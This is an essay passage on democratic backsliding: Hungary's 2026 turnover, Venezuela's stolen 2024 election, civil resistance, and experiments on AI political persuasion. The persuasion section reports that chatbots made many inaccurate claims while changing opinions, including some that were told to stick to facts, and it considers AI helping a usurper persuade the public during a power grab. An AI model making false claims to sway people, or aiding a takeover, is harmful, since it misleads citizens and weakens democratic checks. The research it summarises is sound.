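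Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. When Graham and Svolik looked only at combinations of party and policy that are common in real elections, the loss was 3.5 points. In contests between a Republican and a Democrat, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate was undemocratic. When their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8 per cent still did, so only about 13 per cent of the candidate's supporters deserted. Republicans and Democrats behaved much the same.

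One to three weeks earlier, the great majority of respondents had correctly rated the same practices as undemocratic. They punished candidates more for extramarital affairs or underpaying tax than for violating democratic principles.

Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which a voter dislikes candidates whose policies are far from her own views and candidates who are undemocratic. With one policy issue, her dissatisfaction with a candidate is *a*(*x* − *c*)² + *d*, where *x* is the policy she wants, *c* is the candidate's policy and *a* is how much she cares about the issue. The penalty *d* applies only if the candidate is undemocratic. If both candidates respect democracy, the line dividing their voters is midway between their policies. If only the right-wing candidate is undemocratic, the line moves to the right by *d* / 2*a*(*c*₁ − *c*₂), where *c*₁ is that candidate's policy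 and *c*₂ is the other's.

Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and *d* is 0.04 times *a*. With candidates at 0.4 and 0.6, the line moves by 0.1, so an undemocratic right-wing candidate loses 10 per cent of the electorate. With candidates at 0.2 and 0.8, the line moves by only 0.033, so the candidate loses about 3 per cent. Voters value democracy as much as before, but fewer of them switch to the other candidate because the two are now three times as far apart.

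These are choices between imaginary candidates. A loss of even 3.5 points would decide many close elections, but Hungary's were not close. In 2022 Fidesz led the opposition alliance by 54 per cent to 34. If 13 per cent of Fidesz voters had switched sides, as in the American experiment, it would still have led by about 47 to 41.5. The American rate may not apply to Hungary, but the calculation suggests that the opposition needed more votes than a principled minority of Fidesz voters could have given it.

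### Montana, and what partisans believe about each other

Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, the May 2017 vote for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a Guardian reporter. Most voters had already sent in absentee ballots, so only those who voted on election day could react. Graham and Svolik compared how each group's vote had changed since November 2016. Election-day voters punished Gianforte by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by 50.2 per cent to 44.1. An assault differs from an attack on democratic institutions, but it was easy to understand, and voters in strongly partisan precincts still did not abandon him.

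Other researchers doubt that voters accept the erosion of democracy only to get policies they want. In the Niskanen Center interview *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Larry Bartels discusses his finding that many Republicans accept anti-democratic measures, and that ethnic antagonism explains this better than support for Donald Trump does. If he is right, some of these voters do not see such measures as a sacrifice they make for policy.

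Alia Braley, Gabriel Lenz and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation in *Why Voters Who Value Democracy Participate in Democratic Backsliding* (2023). They found that American partisans were more willing to break democratic norms if they thought the other side would break them too, and that they overestimated how willing the other side was. After the researchers told them what their opponents really thought, participants became more committed to democratic norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

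Both sides may prefer to keep the rules, but each expects the other to cheat, which is a failure of common knowledge. That expectation also suggests why a leader who is weakening democracy would accuse his opponents of serving foreign powers, as Orbán often did. The experiments measured attitudes soon after people had read accurate figures. In Hungary, a correction would have had to compete with pro-government media for years, and it would have been false to tell opposition voters that Fidesz leaders respected the rules.

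### April 2026

Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won the election of 12 April 2026 with 53.18 per cent of the list vote to Fidesz's 38.61 per cent, on a record turnout of 79.56 per cent (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary election 2026*, 2026). Magyar said that Tisza had won 96 of the 106 districts (XpatLoop, *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority in Hungary*, 2026). Orbán's electoral law now worked against Fidesz, which received 26.13 per cent of the seats (bne IntelliNews, *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza*, 2026), far below its share of the vote.

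Magyar had spent two decades around Fidesz as a diplomat and state-company executive, and had been married to Orbán's justice minister, Judit Varga. In February 2024 the news site 444 reported that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, Varga left politics, and Magyar broke with Fidesz in an interview that millions watched on Partizán, a YouTube channel outside the party's control. He then took over Tisza, a party few people had heard of (DW's *Magyar's Tisza secures two-thirds majority in parliament* (2026)).

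The scandal hurt Fidesz, which presented itself as the defender of families and children, but it had little to do with courts or electoral law. American voters had likewise punished personal misconduct more than attacks on democracy. Magyar also offered conservative voters an alternative much closer to their views than the left had been, which in Graham and Svolik's model makes voters more willing to abandon an undemocratic party. Fidesz received about 600,000 fewer votes than in 2022, while Tisza won 1.4 million more than the six-party alliance had. Turnout rose by about ten points, so some of Tisza's gain must have come from people who had not voted before.

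Other causes are hard to separate from these. Inflation had passed 25 per cent in early 2023, and the economy barely grew afterwards. Dobrev argues that Orbán could not have built his system without EU money, and that it collapsed soon after the money stopped in 2022. The timing fits, but the Commission released a large part of the funds in 2023, and Hungary's economy had other problems. The government's control of information was not enough to keep it in power. The European Parliament had warned before the vote that networks linked to the ruling party were spreading deepfake videos, though one election is too little evidence to judge how persuasive such videos are.

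Orbán conceded on election night. The opposition had built its support over two years in a system that gave Fidesz large advantages but still counted votes honestly. Nobody knows whether Orbán would have accepted a narrow defeat.

### Undoing the system with the same majority

Magyar could change the constitution because the electoral law gave his party, Tisza, 141 seats for 53 per cent of the vote. If the parties in parliament had shared the seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had about 109, enough to govern but 24 short of the two-thirds majority he needed. Orbán's appointees could then have stayed in their posts for years.

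On 13 July parliament passed a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán appointee, and set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed the court's president, Péter Polt. It also limited members of parliament to 12 years' service, including years already served, and created an office to recover stolen public assets. In August parliament elected as president András Baka, the judge who had lost his post after criticising the 2011 retirement law.

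Orbán, too, had used a retirement age to remove judges. Sulyok said his removal "inflicts a deep wound on the constitutional values of democracy". According to ČT24, Amnesty International complained that the government had skipped the legally required public consultation and left five days for informal discussion. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the dismissals of Sulyok and Polt dangerous but necessary. Another amendment, in June, limits prime ministers to eight years in office and counts all service since 1990, so Orbán, who served for 20, cannot return to the post. Fidesz calls this retroactive, while Tisza replies that it applies only to future terms and will bind Magyar too (Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier*).

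Some of the reforms reduce the government's own power, which Orbán's rarely did. Constitutional Court judges will elect their own president and can again review some budget laws. The new media law gives opposition nominees and professional organisations a role in supervising public broadcasting. The government has ended rule by decree, abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. In May the Commission said it was ready to release €16.4 billion, with another €2.2 billion to follow further reforms (RMF24's *Bruksela odpuszcza Węgrom. Jesienią zamknięcie wieloletniej procedury*). Global Rift reported that by late November the EU had unlocked €4.2 billion and lifted the anti-corruption restrictions it imposed in 2022.

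Changing the law has been easier than changing what Orbán's allies own. KESMA still holds hundreds of media outlets, and parliament cannot give their readers an alternative by passing a law. The EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, told the European Parliament on 24 November that problems remained with the allocation of court cases, oversight of secret surveillance and the distribution of state advertising. Magyar himself has intervened in two appointments at the public media. In September the government had still not repealed a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition.

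The European Parliament is due to vote in December on a resolution that could lead to the end of the Article 7 procedure, which requires a two-thirds majority. Centre-right members want to close it, while Social Democrats and Greens want more evidence first. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) reports that Fidesz's allies, who have always opposed the procedure, now say Magyar's government holds political prisoners. Investigators have opened corruption cases against several former ministers, and Orbán's brother Áron is in custody on suspicion of helping Vietnamese citizens enter the EU for payment. Whether these are overdue prosecutions or revenge will depend on the evidence and on how independently the courts judge it.

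### How often do democracies recover?

Researchers at the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Sweden have compared every democratic decline like Hungary's since 1900. They measure democracy on an index from 0 to 1 that combines experts' ratings of elections, freedom of expression and other features. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2024), Marina Nord and colleagues found that about half of these declines turned into recoveries, as did 73 per cent of the declines in the past 30 years. About 90 per cent of the recoveries restored democracy to its earlier level or improved on it.

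Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, think this picture is dangerously optimistic. They look at the 68 cases, which V-Dem calls U-turns, in which a country declined and then returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy. In 36 of them the country was not a democracy either before the decline or after the recovery, so these cases are poor evidence that democracies are resilient. In two more, the country began as a democracy and did not fully become one again.

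They then test whether the remaining recoveries lasted, and a recovery passes if the country's score does not fall by more than 0.05 over the next five years. Before 1994, 81.8 per cent passed. Since then only 10.5 per cent have, and the two that passed, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

The recent figure is based on few cases. It corresponds to two of 19, although the accepted manuscript also gives a total of 21. Five of the recent recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to know whether they would last. But even if all five lasted, the total would be only seven of 19, and the decline since 1994 would still be large.

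A hypothetical country shows how the same history can support both views. Its score falls from 0.75 to 0.45, returns to 0.74 after an election and slips to 0.68 four years later. V-Dem's researchers would record a recovery. Bianchi and colleagues would record a failure because the score then fell by 0.06, even though they would still class the country as a democracy, since its score is well above their threshold of 0.5.

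Levitsky and Way (2023), in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, address something closer to that last question. They find that the vast majority of countries that became democratic between 1975 and 2000 stayed democratic after the favourable international conditions that had helped them do so ended. The scores themselves are also disputed. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, as summarised in *Global Challenges to Democracy*, argue that experts may have become stricter over time, which would mean that part of the measured decline reflects the raters. A test that depends on a change of 0.05 is especially vulnerable to that problem.

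The advice that Bianchi and colleagues draw from individual countries depends less on the definitions. If a new government follows every procedure, the old leader's appointees may block its reforms. In Poland after 2023, a hostile president and constitutional court obstructed Donald Tusk in this way. But if a government breaks the rules to remove such appointees, it weakens respect for law and sets an example for its successors. Magyar's two-thirds majority spared him Tusk's problem, but it also means nobody in parliament can stop him from repeating Orbán's methods. Hungary's next election is due in 2030, a year before its recovery could pass the five-year test.

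## Venezuela, 2024: proof of a stolen election without the power to enforce it

Unlike Viktor Orbán, who conceded on the night he lost, President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela refused to concede after losing by a far wider margin on 28 July 2024. His opponents proved he had lost by publishing printed results from more than four-fifths of the country's voting machines, but he stayed in office for another 17 months, until US forces captured him. His vice-president then took over.

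### How Venezuela lost its checks

For four decades after 1958, two parties competed for power in Venezuela and handed it over when they lost. By the 1990s corruption and falling living standards had discredited both. Hugo Chávez, a former paratroop commander who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in 1998. In his AXRP interview, Tom Davidson calls Venezuela the best case study of an executive coup from start to finish, because it went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian country by 2020.

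In 1999 an assembly dominated by Chávez's supporters wrote a new constitution, which voters approved. In 2004 his majority in parliament enlarged the top court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with allies. The government refused to renew the licence of a television channel that criticised it in 2007, and voters abolished term limits in 2009. Chávez died in 2013, and Maduro narrowly won the election to replace him.

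The opposition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2015. By then parliament could no longer act as a check, because the court declared its decisions void. In 2017 Maduro created a rival assembly. The opposition boycotted the election for it, and the new assembly took over parliament's powers.

### Oil money

Oil provided most of Venezuela's export earnings. A government funded by oil sales needs wells, buyers and a small skilled workforce, so it depends less on the work and taxes of most of its citizens.

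That workforce tried to use its leverage in December 2002, when managers and workers at the state oil company stopped production to force Chávez out. He dismissed about 18,000 of them, nearly half the company's staff, and restarted the wells with loyal employees and soldiers. The industry suffered for years, but the strike failed within about two months.

Chávez's opponents then petitioned for a referendum to remove him. Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, notes that Chávez was unpopular and might well have lost if the vote had been held promptly. The government delayed it until August 2004. By then a sudden rise in the oil price had helped restore his popularity, and official results gave him 59 per cent of the vote.

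Political scientists disagree about how general this pattern is. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Venezuela supports both sides, since oil had also paid for its forty years of democracy.

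The fall in oil income after 2014 did not bring Maduro down either, although the economy collapsed and more than 7.7 million people left the country. He could no longer afford to please most voters, but he could still reward the people who protected him. Revenue that does not depend on citizens weakens one kind of leverage they have over a ruler, and AI might one day provide such revenue too. How a ruler uses it depends on which other checks remain.

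### Collecting the tally sheets

María Corina Machado won the opposition's primary for the 2024 presidential election, but the authorities barred her from office and the National Electoral Council (CNE) did not let her run. The CNE also failed to register her replacement, which it blamed on a technical fault. It accepted the opposition's third choice, Edmundo González.

The voting machines were hard to rig. Each one prints a receipt, which the voter checks and puts in a ballot box. When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet several feet long, with the totals, signatures, security codes and a QR code. Poll workers then open a random sample of the boxes and count the receipts by hand, in front of party witnesses. The rules required this for about 55 per cent of machines, though a Venezuelan journalist told Kronick that the real share was probably nearer 30 per cent.

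Every party's witness has a right to a copy of the tally sheet. The opposition expected the CNE to announce a false result, so it spent months training people to collect these copies. ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets* describes how 90,000 party representatives learned the rules that allowed them to stay beside the machines. They scanned the QR codes with an app that immediately sent the results to campaign staff. Other volunteers carried the paper sheets to hidden scanners by motorcycle, car, bicycle and boat.

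Officials and soldiers kept some witnesses out. In one case that VOA recounts from The Guardian, a soldier locked an observer in a bathroom until the polling station closed. An election official then secretly gave the observer a copy of the sheet. Within 24 hours of the polls closing, Machado announced that the opposition had more than 70 per cent of the sheets. The opposition put them online, where voters could look up the machine they had used.

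The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) compares these results with the official ones. The Center, a US organisation, observed the election at the CNE's invitation.

| Source of the figures | Share of results included | González | Maduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNE, 29 July | 80% | 4,445,978 (44.2%) | 5,150,092 (51.2%) |
| CNE, 2 August | About 97% | 5,326,104 (43.2%) | 6,408,844 (52.0%) |
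| Published tally sheets | 81.7% | 7,156,462 (67.1%) | 3,241,461 (30.4%) |
| Published sheets, plus every possible missing vote for Maduro | 100% | 7,156,462 (50.2%) | 6,818,005 (47.8%) |

The last row shows that the missing sheets could not have changed the winner, even if they came from places where Maduro was strong. The polling stations without sheets had 3,576,544 registered voters, and González was ahead by 3,915,001 votes, so Maduro would have lost even if all of those people had voted for him.

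### Checking the proof

The calculation is reliable only if the sheets are authentic, and the government called them forgeries. Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024), in *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results*, decoded almost 24,000 of the images for the Associated Press and confirmed that they showed a large lead for González, but could not establish that the sheets were authentic.

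Other checks went further. The Carter Center examined original sheets and found that they had the CNE's own security paper, signatures and codes. It also compared the published data with photographs of 100 randomly chosen sheets and found no discrepancies. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024), written by four specialists the CNE had also invited, found all the expected security features on a small sample of sheets.

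According to Kronick, to forge the tally sheets the opposition would have had to reprogram machines from a government-chosen supplier to print correct receipts for voters but false totals. Hand counts across the country would then have exposed the difference. Maduro's witnesses had their own copies of the tally sheets, and officials had the forms from the hand counts, yet neither group produced credible evidence that the totals were wrong.

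The CNE published no results by polling station. It said a cyberattack on its website had prevented it from doing so, though it could have given the parties the figures on a flash drive. It also cancelled three audits that might have settled the dispute. The UN panel knew of no precedent in modern democratic elections for announcing a winner without publishing or sharing detailed results.

The official totals also looked odd. The CNE's first announcement counted 10,058,774 votes for all candidates. Maduro's total was exactly 51.2 per cent of that number, rounded to the nearest vote, González's was exactly 44.2 per cent, and the other candidates' combined total was exactly 4.6 per cent. In a real count, each candidate has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on the vote closest to an exact tenth of a per cent, so the chance for two at once is about 1 in 100 million. Someone had almost certainly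 calculated the votes from the percentages. A careless official who knew only the rounded percentages might have done that, so the pattern alone does not prove fraud.

### Why Maduro stayed in power

Maduro had kept a voting system that could prove he had lost. *How Maduro Stole Venezuela's Vote* (Corrales and Kronick, 2025) explains that Chávez introduced it when he was popular and wanted to defend real victories against false accusations. It did the same for Maduro in 2013, when a full hand count of the receipts confirmed his narrow win. Keeping the system meant that everyone could verify a win, and because the armed forces were loyal, he could stay in power even if he lost.

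A similar dispute had occurred on a smaller scale in the state of Barinas in 2021. The opposition's candidate for governor used tally sheets to show that he had won, and the CNE seemed ready to accept them, but the Supreme Tribunal ruled that he could not hold office.

In 2024 Maduro asked the same court to verify his victory. The court published no method, excluded the opposition's representatives from the examination and confirmed the result on 22 August. The government already controlled the CNE and all three branches of the state, so González had no independent institution to appeal to.

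Protests began the day after the election. The UN panel noted reports of more than 20 deaths and over 1,000 detentions by 2 August, and the rights group Foro Penal had counted more than 1,500 illegal arrests by 20 August. Machado went into hiding. González fled to Spain in September after learning that he might be arrested.

Soldiers almost certainly knew the result, since more than 230,000 of them had guarded the election. A Carter Center expert told the Organization of American States that the ruling party and others "know the truth", according to CBS News. An officer could learn from the tally sheets how citizens had voted, but before refusing orders himself, he also needed to know whether other officers would refuse. According to the US think tank CFR, Maduro rewarded generals with control of parts of the economy and organised crime, while Venezuelan and Cuban counterintelligence agents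 kidnapped and tortured those suspected of disloyalty. An officer who discussed refusing with a colleague therefore took a serious risk.

In Seoul, a vote in parliament gave soldiers a lawful reason to withdraw and a moment to do it together. Venezuelan soldiers had neither, because the court had given Maduro's claim a legal form. Detection, recognition and common knowledge among the public were as strong as in any of the five cases. Millions voted and thousands protested, so Venezuelans were also willing to act, but the opposition lacked leverage over the people with guns.

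### What US force changed

Maduro began a third term in January 2025. US forces seized him amid bombing in the early hours of 3 January 2026, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). The Supreme Tribunal, which had confirmed his victory in 2024, then ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take office.

Eleven months later Rodríguez was still acting president. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports that on 3 December neither she nor the CNE had set a date for a vote, though she had promised one several times. US officials want a new Supreme Tribunal by the end of the year and then a new CNE. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, starting a six-month period for an election. Diario Las Américas' *Transición política en Venezuela es parte de un acuerdo bipartidista en EEUU* (2026) gives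 July 2027 as the expected date. Rodríguez replied that decisions about Venezuela's transformation would be made in Venezuela.

Machado, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2025, returned on 25 October after ten months in exile and is calling for an election in 2027. Polls suggest she would win by at least 30 percentage points, according to a New Yorker profile summarised in The Rio Times' *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026). But the White House still supports Rodríguez, and the government's talks with part of the opposition, which began in August, exclude Machado.

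The opposition won the election, proved it and persuaded the United States to recognise González as the winner, but it did not remove Maduro. US forces removed him in a raid and left his allies in charge of the courts, parliament and armed forces. The proof of the 2024 result may have made the raid easier to justify, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason for it, since Washington then worked with Maduro's vice-president and made an oil agreement with her government instead of installing González. Few people who expect democracies to defend themselves are relying on a foreign army, and nobody could rely on one against a usurper who controlled the world's strongest military.

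### How often mass resistance works

The Venezuelan opposition's failure to take power was less unusual than the quality of its proof that it had won. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. The study includes only campaigns that grew large enough for researchers to notice, so these rates probably overstate the chances of a movement that is just beginning.

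Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns do better partly because more people can join them. A large and varied crowd is likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours, which makes soldiers more reluctant to shoot. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides or refused orders, though this may be partly because soldiers desert a government they already think is about to fall.

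Bangladesh is a close comparison. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country on 5 August 2024, eight days after Venezuela's election. Her forces had killed hundreds of protesters over the previous weeks, but the army then decided not to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The protesters had no document as conclusive as Venezuela's tally sheets, but the army was unwilling to save the government.

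Chenoweth later popularised the "3.5 per cent rule", which holds that no campaign in the data failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. In Venezuela that would be about a million people. González's votes on the published sheets alone equalled about a quarter of the population, but voting in secret is much safer than facing soldiers in the street.

In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth warned against treating the 3.5 per cent rule as a law. The rule describes past campaigns whose members did not know about any threshold, and a government that knows the number can prepare for it. Bahrain's uprising, which began in 2011, failed although more than 6 per cent of the population joined it. The monarchy recruited many of its police and soldiers abroad and received help from Saudi troops, so the crowds had fewer ties to the men facing them. Many other campaigns succeeded without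 reaching 3.5 per cent.

Nonviolent campaigns now succeed less often, too. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 per cent of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8 per cent. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth adds that movements came to rely on street protests, which social media makes easy to organise, while neglecting strikes and the slower work of building organisations. More of them had violent fringes, which can frighten off supporters and unite the security forces.

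Governments also became better at dividing movements, blaming foreigners and punishing organisers without provoking a larger backlash. The data cannot separate these explanations, because better repression may have caused the smaller crowds. Venezuela's opposition had built the kind of organisation that Chenoweth recommends, with tens of thousands of disciplined volunteers, and still could not win over the army.

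### Surveillance and protest

Digital surveillance could make resistance less likely before soldiers have to choose. The best-known evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined news reports of unrest with local government purchasing records from the 2010s and found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest.

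People protest more in good weather, which the police do not control, so the researchers used weather to test whether the purchases worked. Good weather increased protests less in places that had already bought more of the technology, which suggests that the technology deterred people. The study covers one autocracy, where censorship may hide some protests from the news, and it does not show whether the same cameras would have that effect under independent courts.

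Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of unrest. In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had helped police detain hundreds of protesters. Police stopped some of them in the Moscow metro before they could reach a demonstration.

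Surveillance has not made protest impossible. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and the government abandoned most of them within weeks. Police then used phone data and cameras to trace some participants. Widely shared anger could still bring out a crowd, but surveillance had made the people in it easier to find afterwards. If that frightens off the first few people next time, Granovetter's model suggests that the rest may stay home too.

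Venezuelan security forces did something similar without advanced AI. They raided dozens of homes with social media videos as their only evidence, according to investigators cited by UN Geneva (2024). Software that matches faces in such videos to an identity database could identify many more people. Police would still have to make the arrests, as they did in 2024.

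## Experiments on AI persuasion and an informed public

Most Venezuelans knew that Maduro had lost the election, but he stayed in power because he controlled the soldiers. A usurper with advanced AI might instead convince people that a power grab is lawful or necessary, or keep them from seeing it at all. But AI could also help people check what their government tells them. Several large experiments have measured how AI changes political opinions, but they provide much less evidence about whether people would notice a power grab.

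### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected almost 77,000 responses from British adults who talked to one of 19 AI models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

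The researchers gave each model one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and invites people to reflect on their own experience. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, so these results give little support to the common fear that AI will win people over by exploiting their personal data.

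Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change a person's mind most. Using these predictions to choose replies raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Neither a usurper nor his opponents would therefore need exclusive access to the best AI to run a persuasive chatbot.

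Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. An automated fact-checker, tested against human professionals, rated 81 per cent of all claims accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, only 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78 per cent under other strategies. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate.

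The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. So people defending a democracy could stick to the truth and a usurper could lie, and neither would be less persuasive for it.

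### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June that has since been revised. Nearly 7,000 participants held about 19,000 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The skilled people included debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and who chose the issues. The best persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000.

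| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research | 9.7 | 4.1 |

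During coaching, the debaters could question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterward, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims they heard barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied.

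These results apply to text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that a friend, or someone speaking in person, might do better against AI.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fading would matter less to a coup plotter, who only needs people to hesitate for a night, although he would have to reach them within hours. A government that weakens courts and elections over a decade, as Orbán's did, would have to keep persuading people, and it is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

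### From opinions to actions

Stopping a takeover requires people to act, and AI can influence their actions too. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

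Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI increased the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most. Giving people more information helped change their opinions but not, as far as the researchers could tell, their actions.

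A forecast of resistance therefore can't assume that people's behaviour will change along with their opinions. These experiments also asked people to take easy, legal steps. Persuading someone to sign a petition is very different from persuading them to face soldiers, or to stay at home when their neighbours go out to protest.

### Voters before real elections

People's views of well-known candidates are harder to change. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the gain remained a month later. They say political advertising usually has an effect of less than one percentage point.

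The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed their candidate than on existing supporters. Tests before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

In Massachusetts, a similar experiment about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than 10 points. Voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. Many steps in a gradual power grab, such as a new way of nominating judges, are also unfamiliar, so AI might sway opinion about them more easily, at least until the parties take sides.

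Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found no advantage for AI over ordinary campaign material in two experiments with 10,417 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should pay the same lower college fees as state residents. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. More than half of each effect remained after five weeks. In the second experiment, short campaign advertisements were at least as persuasive as a newer chatbot.

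The two teams' chatbots worked very differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues based their instructions on training materials for canvassers, and their chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about 300 words in each reply and concentrated on facts. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that interactive or personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the advantage of conversation may depend on how researchers set it up.

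### How many votes could a chatbot change?

Participants in these studies had agreed to take part, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods. However, they found that traditional campaigns were much easier to expand.

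A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many people talk to it and when, as an example shows. Suppose 10 million people vote in a two-candidate election, and a conversation moves support by 2.5 points, as in the American experiment. Assume this means that 2.5 of every 100 people who talk to the chatbot switch candidates, that a third of those who switch stay persuaded for a month, and that only one side has a chatbot. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

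| When the conversations take place | Voters reached | Switch at once | Still persuaded on election day | Change in margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month before the vote | 5% | 12,500 | About 4,200 | 0.08 |
| A month before the vote | 50% | 125,000 | About 42,000 | 0.8 |
| The day before the vote | 100% | 250,000 | 250,000 | 5 |

The first assumption is rough, since a voter whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 13 out of 100 will still vote for the other candidate. But the comparison between rows does not depend on it, and the same chatbot has 60 times as much effect in the last row as in the first. Even 5 points would not have changed the result of Hungary's 2022 election, which Fidesz won by 20, but it could decide a close referendum on a president's powers.

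### When the chatbot is already an adviser

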